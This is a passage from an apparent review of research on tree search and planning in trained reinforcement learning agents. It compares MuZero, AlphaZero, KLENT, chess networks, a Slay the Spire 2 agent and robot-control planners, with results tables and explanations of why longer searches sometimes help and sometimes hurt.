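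An agent that trained and played without the rules made the defensive move 13.8% of the time, and one that trained with them but played without them made it 26.3% of the time. With the rules on in testing, both agents reached 100%. Using the rules in testing thus raised the rate by 86.2 percentage points for the first agent and 73.7 for the second, so the gain depended on whether the agent had also trained with them. The comparison exaggerates how common such interactions between training and testing are, because the rules in testing almost guaranteed a correct move and neither agent could exceed 100%. But Li and colleagues' general point, that the effect of an untested combination can be learned only by testing it, also applies to Hamrick's experiment.

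Hessel and colleagues tested something close to one of the missing combinations in 9×9 Go. Without any search, their agent Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi, fewer than an agent that used 150 simulations per move in both training and testing. Letting Muesli search only in testing closed part of the gap. The remaining gap suggests that search in training gave the other agent a benefit that search in testing could not replace, though the two agents' update rules also differed.

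### Training without search

Muesli still used a learned model in training. KLENT, the agent in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026), uses neither a model nor search. Its network estimates the value of every action, and KLENT raises the probability of actions with high estimates, with separate penalties for changing the policy too quickly and for becoming too certain. KLENT thus improves its policy much as MuZero does, but uses the network's direct estimates of action values instead of values from a search.

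Ota and colleagues compared KLENT with AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero in 9×9 Go, Hex, Othello and small versions of chess and shogi. KLENT's cached policy reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents after 75 million simulator evaluations, while Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million. KLENT's advantage was clearest in Go and Hex, where a player has dozens of legal moves and search takes a lot of computation.

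After training for 800 million simulator evaluations, every agent was tested with 800 simulations per move. KLENT won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. In Go the figures were 89%, 37% and 7%. An agent can therefore make good use of search in testing without having trained with it.

These results do not rule out that search is useful in training. Counting simulator evaluations puts search-based methods at a disadvantage because they use many for each move. KLENT also learns its values from a different kind of return, which Ota and colleagues found contributed much of its strength in Go and Hex. They leave open whether AlphaZero would win with far more computation. KLENT does show that search is only one way to produce good policy targets, even in board games where researchers long regarded it as essential.

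Search may be harder to replace when rewards are rare. *PriorZero* (2026) describes an agent for text adventure games that combines tree search with suggestions from a language model. Disabling the search made the agent weaker and less stable, which the paper attributes to the loss of search-based policy targets. But the comparison removes all uses of search at once, so the loss of search-generated data or of search during testing could also be responsible.

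### When the cached policy falls behind

The difference between Data and Learn+Data has a close parallel in robot control. TD-MPC2 chooses its actions by planning with a learned model, but trains its policy network with a model-free method. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's planner with its cached policy. The two performed about equally well at making a simple walker run. On harder tasks, running with a humanoid or a dog, the planner did well but the cached policy did poorly, even though it had learned from the planner's data.

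A weak cached policy also harms the planner. TD-MPC2's cached values estimate the return from following the cached policy, and the planner uses these values wherever its imagined paths end. It therefore evaluates distant states by how well the much weaker cached policy would do from there. Wang and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the planner, as MuZero does. This improved both the policy and the planner, with the largest gains on difficult movement tasks. In Hamrick and colleagues' Humanoid task, which only requires the body to stand, search-based targets had added just 1.5 points to the Data agent's score.

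Training a policy to imitate search does not always work. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that searches in much the same way as Gumbel MuZero. Four attempts to train its policy on the search's choices failed to retain the gain from searching. In one, 619 training updates changed the win rate by −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to +3.1. Search added little to begin with, so the policy could have learned to reproduce part of the gain without the experiment detecting it.

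Hamrick and colleagues also suggest that search during testing adds so little in most of their tasks because popular benchmarks, perhaps including Sokoban, may not demand much sophisticated reasoning. Their tasks were also mostly deterministic, with little hidden information, and each agent trained on only one task. In Sokoban, however, the gain is more likely to be small because the agent has already stored the results of planning during training. Without search during testing, agents that had learned from tree search scored 88%, while those that had learned from one-step targets scored 0%, although both trained on data generated with search.

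## What happens when the search budget changes after training

Researchers have tested agents for video games, Go, Hex and chess by freezing the trained network and varying only the search. In some games a longer search lowers the score, while in Go adding search to a trained network has raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

### More simulations than in training

Hamrick and colleagues varied the search of fully trained MuZero agents on seven of their eight tasks, all except Go. Full MuZero scored a median of 7.4 percentage points more than agents without search. The comparison of the five variants gave a larger gain of 9.7 points because it included Go, without which the gain would be 7.5 points.

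With 625 simulations, 12 to 60 times as many as in training, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points lower than with their usual budget. This loss is more than half as large as the gain from using search at all.

The effect differed between tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the reward, first with MuZero's learned model and then with the real game simulator in its place. An asterisk marks correlations that are not statistically significant.

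| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 0.32* | 0.48 |
| Cheetah | 0.25* | 0.76 |
| Hero | −0.12* | 0.08* |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23* | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |

With the learned model, longer searches reliably improved performance only in Acrobot and Sokoban, and they hurt it in Minipacman. With the simulator, they improved performance in every environment except Hero. The improvements were mostly small. Searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations with the simulator raised the score above the baseline by a median of only about 2 points.

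Ms. Pacman was the main exception, with a score that more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain comes from information that isn't in the few screens the agent sees. The ghosts become edible for a while and then turn dangerous again, and the screens don't show when this will happen. Searching with the real game reveals the timing, so the agent can chase a ghost until the last safe moment. Hamrick and colleagues point out that search with a realistic model might not produce the same gain.

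They suggest that the extra computation might be better spent on training, by searching stored positions again as MuZero Reanalyze does.

### Long searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search helped much more in Go. Their network trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. After training, it kept getting stronger as they raised the search time to ten seconds, or about 80,000 simulations at the same speed. Throughout this increase, it played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, so errors in the learned model did not noticeably weaken its play.

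The Atari agents used 50 simulations per move in training. Their mean score over 57 games rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and fell a little with much longer searches. They played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the cached policy.

In Ms. Pacman, search kept a steady advantage over the cached policy throughout training. Hamrick's experiment showed no clear trend, but these results can both be true if the first few dozen simulations provide most of the benefit and several hundred more add nothing or slightly hurt performance.

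Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* by training MuZero with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They then compared the predicted future with the real one. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate a few steps ahead but blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman blurred or disappeared, and the errors generally grew faster.

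The agents had trained with only 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari. When Guei and colleagues varied the budget afterwards, the results followed the same division:

- In Go and Gomoku, more simulations produced better play.
- In Pong, the budget made no difference, because the agent already played almost perfectly.
- In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the score fell once the budget reached thousands of simulations.

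Long searches help in Go even though the value estimates get worse with every imagined step, as Guei and colleagues found. MuZero trains its model to predict five steps ahead, but a Go search with 400 simulations reaches an average depth of about 15. The search chooses moves by averages of many values, and errors can cancel in an average. If four estimates are off by +0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.1, their average is off by only −0.025. In Go, values averaged over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate than single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because most errors had the same sign, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

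Guei and colleagues connect this to a classical result about tree search, which guarantees that the search will settle on the best action as the number of simulations grows. The guarantee covers random errors that average out to zero, but not errors that persistently favour one action over another. With persistent errors, a longer search can strengthen the preference for the wrong move.

A larger tree also contains more positions that could never occur. MuZero's model has no rule that ends the game, so in Gomoku the search continues past a finished row of five, and does so more often with 1,600 simulations than with fewer. These impossible positions did little harm because the predicted values stayed close to the true result for about ten steps after the game ended.

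### Exchanging training for search in Hex

If search makes up for what a network hasn't learned, a better-trained network should need less of it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search additional training can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, always with a search tree of 64 nodes, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then varied the tree size from 1 node to 512 for some of the 9×9 snapshots. A tree with one node contains only the current position, so the agent plays from its cached policy.

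Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew. Different combinations of training and search could reach the same rating, and the pattern among them was simple. An agent with ten times as much training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well, until its tree was down to a single node. As a formula,

search compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

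where the exponent is log 15 / log 10.

Suppose an agent needs to search 450 nodes per move to reach a certain rating. If network size stays the same, ten times the training lowers this to 30 nodes, and a hundred times lowers it to 2. To match a 64-node search with the cached policy alone, the agent needs about 34 times the training, since 34^1.18 is about 64. A larger network takes more compute to evaluate each node, so the same reduction in search compute leaves an even smaller tree.

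Training happens once, but search uses compute at every move. Increasing training tenfold adds nine times the original training compute and cuts all later search compute to one fifteenth. This lowers total compute only if the agent would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times its original training compute on search. Longer training therefore makes sense for an agent that will play millions of games, but one that will face only a few opponents should rely on search.

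Jones also found that ten times the training compute raised an agent's rating by about 500 Elo points when the agent was well short of perfect play. Given the exchange rate between training and search, ten times the search would add roughly 425 points. The gain must disappear as agents approach perfect play, because a perfect agent can't improve.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, since a search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve the policy for all of them. The measured trade-off between search compute and training compute was closer to even. The measurements cover only playing strength, so they don't show whether the better-trained network has learned to look ahead internally or has learned better rules of thumb.

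### Go and chess without search

AlphaGo Zero shows how much a very strong player can depend on search. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the full program was rated 5,185 Elo, while its network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points below its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), so the 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Ratings this far apart depend on games against opponents in between, and nobody could confirm the figure by playing the match.

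Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, provides a more detailed picture for chess. He trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight GPUs, with a search that grew from 300 to 800 visits per move. He then froze the network and played it against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, with five different search budgets:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
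|---|---|---|
| None (cached policy) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches provide half of the total 1,593-point gain, and each tenfold increase after that adds less than the one before. Each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The last two gains may be slightly too low, because at the largest budgets Braun's program followed 4 or 16 paths through the tree at once, and each path started without the results of the others. The network's rating was still rising at 125 times the largest search it had trained with.

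A network can play chess without search better than the cached policy rated 1,658 Elo. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a much larger DeepMind network that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations. It estimates the value of each legal move once and plays the one with the highest estimate. It reached 2,895 Elo in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which the paper calls grandmaster strength, but it did not fully match Stockfish.

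When playing without search, the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, are stronger still. *Chessformer* (2026) presents one with 191 million parameters that was trained on the results of Leela's searches. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the policy network won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider the label "grandmaster" too generous, because the evidence consists of that match and fast online games, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments.

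Search is still useful in chess. *Chessformer* also reports that the new network made the full Leela engine stronger, and that Leela, using search, won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish competed. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Leela with search was rated 3,444 on a list for chess engines in April 2026, and Stockfish was rated 3,652. These ratings can't be compared directly with DeepMind's 2,895, which comes from games against humans.

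Turning off the search may also be an unfair test of cached policies, because a network that has learned to imitate a search may not be the best possible player without one. Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons. Visit counts are only a rough guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. The training games also come from a stronger player, so a network on its own gets into positions that those games rarely contain. If these mismatches weaken the network a lot, the test would underestimate how well a cached policy can play.

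Miłosz and colleagues tested this by training Leela's network further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a set of chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of mates in four moves, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose only slightly. The mismatch therefore seems to weaken this network only slightly, unless a different training method could recover more.

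Their analysis of the original network's mistakes also suggests why a short search is so effective. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the network had ranked the correct move second, so a search guided by that ranking would try the move almost immediately.

### Search in a game of chance

*AlphaDefect*, from November 2026, tests search in Slay the Spire 2, which, unlike Go and chess, has hidden information and depends heavily on luck. The player builds a deck of cards over hundreds of decisions and wins only by defeating two final bosses in a row. The order of the draw pile is hidden, and enemies can behave randomly.

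The researchers trained the network with a model-free method, without search. They added search afterwards, only in difficult fights and only for decisions where the network's most probable action had a probability below 0.9. Each search ran at most 32 simulations. The order of the cards is hidden, so each simulation reshuffled the unseen cards.

Each of the game's six characters has its own network. For three of them, the agent searched only in the two final boss fights. For the other three, it searched in all fights against bosses and elites, which are especially strong enemies.

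| Character | Fights with search | Wins without search | Wins with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Final bosses | 76.7% | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| Regent | Final bosses | 74.1% | 77.2% | 3.1 |
| Silent | Final bosses | 71.3% | 74.0% | 2.7 |
| Fool | All bosses and elites | 62.2% | 68.0% | 5.8 |
| Ironclad | All bosses and elites | 67.9% | 73.1% | 5.2 |
| Necrobinder | All bosses and elites | 63.1% | 67.6% | 4.5 |

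The researchers chose the Fool's search settings on the same games they used for this comparison, which can inflate the result. On new games, the Fool gained 4.2 points, the Regent 5.6 and the Silent 2.4. The Defect gained 6.4 points on a later version of Slay the Spire 2 with search in all boss and elite fights.

These gains are small next to those in chess, but the search had limited room to help. In the test without search, the Defect lost 349 of 1,500 games, 241 of them in the final two fights. Winning all 241 would have added 16 percentage points to the win rate, so the 3.6-point gain is a little over a fifth of the most that a search in those fights could achieve.

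Some of those games probably couldn't have been saved without knowing the random outcomes in advance. The researchers returned to the 241 positions just before the final fights and replayed them with new random outcomes. The network won both fights from 41% of the positions without search and from 46% with it. A separate solver, which was given all the random outcomes in advance and had two minutes per fight, won from 79%. As with the Ms. Pacman simulator, this comparison mixes two advantages, because the solver searched much more thoroughly and also had information that no fair player could have.

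### What determines the gain

Search adds most in games that demand precision. A player that finds the right move 94% of the time will complete a sequence of four moves only 78% of the time, and in a forced checkmate a single wrong move can let the opponent escape. This is why Leela's network can play at master level and still miss nearly a quarter of mates in four. A search can check the sequence to the end. In many Atari games, a slightly worse move loses the agent only a fraction of a second, which it can make up with the next move.

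The gain in score from search depends on the opponent's strength. In Braun's matches, the network without search scored 44% against Stockfish with 1,000 nodes per move, which had a rating of about 1,700. The network's rating with 100 searches implies a score of about 99% against the same opponent, a gain of 55 percentage points. Against Stockfish with 100,000 nodes, rated about 3,100, the same improvement would raise the expected score from almost zero to 2.4%. A win rate against one fixed opponent, such as MuZero's 72% against Pachi in Hamrick's Go experiment, can therefore make the same search look vital or nearly useless, depending on the opponent.

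Opponents also differ in the mistakes they punish. DeepMind's chess network had a rating of 2,895 against humans but, as Miłosz and colleagues note, only 2,299 in a tournament against engines. The gap arises partly because the two rating scales don't match, and probably also because an engine finds the one reply that refutes a careless move, which a human with a few minutes on the clock often misses. Single-player games have no opponent to exploit a flawed plan.

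A search can stay useful as it grows if its model is accurate. Braun's program searched with the exact rules of chess and was still gaining at 100,000 searches per move, while the Atari agents, whose models blurred ghosts and left out balls, stopped gaining after about a hundred. In Slay the Spire 2, even perfect knowledge of the rules can't predict the order of a shuffled deck, so the search has to average over many possible futures, and 32 simulations cover few of them. An accurate model doesn't guarantee a gain either, as the results in Hero show, because the search also relies on the cached values and the policy prior.

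Training can reduce the gain from search by improving the cached policy, but it can also restore that gain by improving the cached values that guide search. Jones's better-trained Hex agents could use smaller search trees because their cached policies left fewer mistakes to correct. In Go, the cached values improved as well, and MuZero's search kept a large advantage throughout training. In Pong, the cached policy had already reached the maximum score, so search could not raise it.

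## Why search depends on the cached policy, and what happens in new environments

A planner with a perfect model can still choose bad moves, because it also has to estimate the value of the positions where its simulated paths end. A trained agent uses cached values for these estimates, and they are reliable only in situations like those it was trained on. The cached policy keeps the search close to those situations, where the estimates are more reliable.

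### Search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search in their trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignores the policy prior. It scores each action by the highest value found below it in the tree, where MuZero uses the average, and then plays the highest-scoring action instead of the most visited one.

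Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when the real game simulator replaced the learned model. The simulator makes no prediction errors and the search ignores the prior, so the cached values had to be at fault. In Sokoban, for example, the agent has five actions, so five simulations let it look one step ahead along each and compare the cached values of the resulting boards. An agent that chose its moves this way did much worse than one that followed its cached policy.

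Hamrick and colleagues' proposed explanation is that values are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. The network learns values from positions the agent reaches, and a well-trained agent seldom reaches positions that follow moves it avoids. Breadth-first search evaluates all of those positions and picks the highest estimate, so it is likely to pick one that is too high.

This happens even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose the agent's usual move is worth 5 and its cached value is exactly 5. Four other moves are worth 4 each, but each of their cached values is independently 1.5 too high or 1.5 too low, with equal probability. A search that picks the highest cached value will pick a worse move if at least one of the four is too high, which happens 15 times out of 16.

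MuZero's tree search is less vulnerable because the policy prior limits how many visits an unlikely move receives. The formula that Grill and colleagues derived for the search policy shows by how much. Take two moves, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The search estimates their values at 0.6 and 0.7, but B is really worth only 0.3, and the search never discovers this:

| How the agent chooses | Probability of A | Probability of B | True expected value |
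|---|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.585 |
| Tree search, about 35 simulations | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.573 |
| Tree search, about 3,900 simulations | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.356 |
| Highest value | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |

The influence of the prior fades as the search grows, so a long search relies on the wrong value almost as much as a search with no prior. Hamrick and colleagues similarly describe depth-limited tree search as lying between the cached policy and breadth-first search, and approaching breadth-first search as the number of simulations increases. This is one reason very long searches can lower an agent's score even in the environment it was trained on. In practice, a longer search also corrects some errors, because it looks further ahead and may reach the trap that makes B a bad move. Whether extra search helps depends on which effect is larger.

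### Where MuZero's model is accurate

The learned model has the same weakness as the cached values because it also learns from what the agent does. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how the model's accuracy depends on the actions it has to evaluate. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright; 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft; and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

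The error measure compares the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicts for a sequence of actions with the sum that the real environment gives for the same actions. When the agents' own policies chose the actions, the model was almost exact one or two steps ahead, but its errors grew steadily up to the five or ten steps it had been trained for.

He and colleagues then evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length, such as all 2⁸ = 256 eight-action sequences from each state in Cart Pole. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This held in all three environments, and the pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because a more settled policy tries fewer alternatives.

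With a model like this, an agent may fail to recognise a better policy than the one that produced the model's data. To test this, He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and used the early models to evaluate the same agent's later policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors. A deeper search is little help in that case, because the model's predictions are inaccurate for the behaviour the search would need to find. The effect was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because that test covered only five steps.

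In the next experiment, He and colleagues measured how much the policy prior protects the search. They ran tree search with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the policy prior or a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the cached values and estimated the value of each new position by playing random moves from it inside the model.

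Search with the learned model and a uniform prior worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, search with the learned model beat the cached policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true model did. It never beat the cached policy in Breakout.

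A policy prior speeds up any search by pointing it at good moves, so this result alone doesn't show that the prior also protects against model errors. Comparing search with the true model and search with the learned model suggests that it does. As the number of simulations grew, the disadvantage of a uniform prior shrank quickly with the true model, as one would expect if the prior only saved time, but not with the learned model.

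He et al. also directly compared the policy prior with a uniform prior in Cart Pole, using agents after 2,000 training steps. They recorded the paths that the search simulated with each prior and checked the model's predictions along them. Compared with the uniform prior, the policy prior led the search to spend more of its visits on actions that the cached policy favoured, and the prediction error along its paths was smaller.

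Removing the cached values makes this a harsh test of MuZero's planning. The model predicts unfamiliar behaviour such as random moves badly, so the random playouts probably added errors that MuZero's normal search avoids. The complete agents, which use cached values, did substantially better with search than without it throughout training in all three environments. In Breakout, where the model without cached values could not improve on the policy, much of the gain from search probably came from those values.

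Some recent planners build the same protection into the search. *VPFlow* (2026) describes an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data to reach goals. Its policy turns random noise into an action, and its planner adjusts the noise instead of the action, so it can propose only actions that the policy could have produced. This search succeeded more often than the policy alone, and more rounds of search generally raised the success rate further. Searching freely over actions worked less well, which the paper attributes to overestimating the advantage of actions outside the data.

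### Failing with a perfect model

A search can fail even with accurate predictions and values, because it may never try the right path. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of states. One action moves the agent a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a state it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

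The agent plans by sampling m random sequences of n actions and choosing the one with the highest value. Its model and value function are both perfect. With A actions to choose from, a random sequence avoids the dead end with probability 1/Aⁿ, so the chance that at least one sample does so is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one sample contains the right action sequence is about 0.63 when the search looks 3 steps ahead, and about one in ten million at 10 steps. Looking a single step ahead would almost certainly succeed, because one of the samples would contain the right action and the value function would score it highest. The longer search does worse here because it delays using a cached value that was already correct.

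A cached policy can make longer searches more likely to succeed. If the agent samples from a policy that picks the right action half the time, rather than a tenth of the time, a 10-step sequence succeeds with probability 1/1,024. A thousand samples then have a 0.62 chance of including a successful sequence, about the same as random sampling over 3 steps. Chang and colleagues note that planners guided by an imperfect policy still struggle over long horizons, which helps explain why many of them look only three steps ahead.

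The calculation applies to planners that sample whole sequences. A tree search would solve the chain easily, since it evaluates the state after each action and would soon find that only one action makes progress. But tree search can also get worse with more computation, even when its values are perfect. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proved this for a family of artificial two-player games. Researchers had found similar behaviour in the 1980s in minimax search, the classic method of chess programs, which assumes that both players choose their best moves.

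Every position in these games is either won or lost. In a won position, at least one move keeps the win, and the critical rate is the probability that any other move loses it. The proof covers games with a critical rate of 1, where every other move loses. It applies to UCT, a version of tree search without a policy prior, when the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N nodes.

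With so much exploration, the search spreads its visits almost evenly over good and bad moves. It judges each move by an average over the positions below it, but deep in the tree the proportion of won positions is nearly the same below a winning move as below a losing one, so the averages no longer distinguish the moves. For N = 100 the constant has to be about 330, far higher than a practical program would use, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the problem in experiments on a range of other games from the family. Unforgiving positions are common in real games too. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the result.

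### Why search helped one agent and harmed another

Chains and artificial games show that search can fail even with a perfect model, but they don't show that this matters for trained agents. Chang and colleagues investigated whether it does, using two agents that control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 normally plans with its learned model before each action. MR.Q also learns a model, but uses it only to train better internal representations, and acts directly from its cached policy. The two networks are similar enough to swap the planner between them, so the researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

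The planner uses model-predictive control. It generates 512 candidate sequences of three actions, 24 of them from the policy network and the rest at random. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and the cached value of the final state:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃))

The planner concentrates the next round of random candidates around the 64 best sequences. After six rounds, it picks one of the best sequences, carries out the first action in that sequence and starts again from the new state.

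Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark, and made MR.Q worse on all 12. The accuracy of their models doesn't explain the difference. The table shows the error in each agent's predicted value V and the change in score from planning. Scores in the first four tasks can't exceed 1,000, while HalfCheetah and Ant come from another benchmark, Gym, where scores are larger.

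| Task | Value error, MR.Q | Value error, TD-MPC2 | Effect of planning on MR.Q | Effect of planning on TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 4.0 | 41.2 | −757 | +234 |
| Walker run | 12.5 | 12.2 | −263 | +158 |
| Acrobot | 3.0 | 7.2 | −107 | +121 |
| Dog stand | 15.5 | 3.7 | −238 | −349 |
| HalfCheetah | 208 | 60 | −8,395 | +6,502 |
| Ant | 137 | 539 | +166 | −1,901 |

On the humanoid standing task, MR.Q's predictions were about ten times as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but MR.Q lost most of its score when it used planning.

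Chang and colleagues trace the harm to how the agents learn values. In this experiment the planner chooses MR.Q's actions during training as well, so it changes the data from which the network learns. The value function, however, learns from the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

in which s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action that the cached policy would take there. The planner often takes a different action.

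Suppose that in s′ the cached policy would brake, but the planner always accelerates. The update uses the estimated value of braking, which the agent never tries. If that estimate is 10 points too high, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the value of the earlier state becomes 9.9 points too high, and the error spreads back to the states before it. An agent acting from its own policy would brake, get a lower return than estimated and correct the estimate. Underestimates do less damage, because training moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values and away from those with low ones. The values therefore become systematically too high, and the planner uses them to score its candidate plans.

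The measurements fit this account. Adding the planner to MR.Q made it overestimate values in nearly every environment, and Ant, the only task where planning helped, had the smallest overestimate. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimates stayed high in Dog stand and four of the Gym tasks, the five tasks where planning harmed its performance.

Using the planner to compute the training targets would remove the mismatch, but each update would need 256 searches, one for each stored experience it uses. MuZero instead reduces the mismatch by training its cached policy to imitate the search. Wang and colleagues did the same for TD-MPC2. Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change much faster during training than the policy's, which makes the planner an unstable target to imitate.

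### Pessimistic values

Their alternative, MRS.Q, adds the planner to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. When MRS.Q computes training targets or scores the end of a plan, it values the policy's action at the lowest of the ten estimates. The estimates for a familiar action might range from 4.9 to 5.1, so taking the minimum changes little. If they range from 3 to 8 because the action is unfamiliar, the minimum is low enough that the agent no longer favors that action.

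The table compares average scores after a million steps of training. Gym scores are scaled so that an older model-free agent scores 1, and the other scores are in thousands of points. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, which is harder to control when it has movable hands. BMPC is Wang and colleagues' agent.

| Agent | Plans before acting | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
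|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Planning cut MR.Q's Gym score by more than half, but once the planner was made pessimistic, it did no harm there and may have helped slightly. On HumanoidBench with hands, MRS.Q scored nearly twice as much as MR.Q. On the Control Suite, it was still slightly behind MR.Q, which doesn't plan, and behind BMPC. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation matters less there because rewards are frequent and smooth and episodes never end early.

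Further tests support overestimation as the main cause. Reducing the ten value functions to two lowered MRS.Q's Gym score by 0.63 and its score with hands by 0.40. Training with all ten but scoring plans by their average instead of their minimum lowered the same scores by 0.33 and 0.19. Using the minimum over ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised its average score on all four benchmarks, though only by 0.02 to 0.11.

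These results weaken the case that search adds little to a trained agent. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that skipping search at test time may be sensible in many standard tasks, because it added so little in theirs. If unreliable values limit what search can do, it may have added little because of the values, rather than because looking ahead isn't useful. But the MRS.Q comparison doesn't isolate the gain from search, because it leaves out an agent with ten value functions and no planner. Planning also slows training. A run on HalfCheetah took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours with ten value functions, and 53 hours with the planner as well.

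Experiments on frozen agents avoid this uncertainty because only the search changes. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a search to trained agents that steer towards a given goal. The search improved five kinds of agent on long journeys and took less than a second. It used a penalty to compensate for errors in the agents' cached values, which researchers had considered too unreliable for planning. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied agents that learn from recorded data, adding deliberately pessimistic values to the planner also generally improved its results, especially when it looked only a few steps ahead.

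An agent gains little from good candidate plans if it can't tell which one is best. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts both actions and future images. The researchers generated 16 candidate plans from each of 64 situations and ran them all to the end. Picking a plan at random succeeded 50.2% of the time. Picking a successful plan whenever one existed would have raised that to 59.4%, but picking by learned value reached 51.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

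### New mazes

Most of these experiments tested agents in the environments where they had trained. A common argument for planning is that it helps in new environments. This is true of a trained agent only if its search can make up for a cached policy and cached values that no longer fit the environment.

Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman. They trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on unseen mazes, some from the same random generator and others with a hand-made layout similar to the one in Ms. Pacman. The agents searched with either their learned model or the real simulator. Because the simulator contains the new maze, any weakness that remains when the agents search with it comes from the policy prior and the cached values.

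When search used the learned model, it helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Search helped more when it used the simulator, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes. Even with the simulator, they began to fall at 3,125 simulations per move, as search relied less on the policy prior and more on value estimates that didn't fit the new maze.

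Training on more mazes helped more than searching longer. In the tests with the simulator, the number of training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the search budget did.

Hamrick and colleagues therefore argue that search won't work well in a new environment if the policy and values guiding it don't carry over, but that if they do, the agent may not need a model at all. Their results also include an intermediate case, in which agents that had trained on only a few mazes had partly useful values and gained the most from an accurate search.

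### New levels and new tasks

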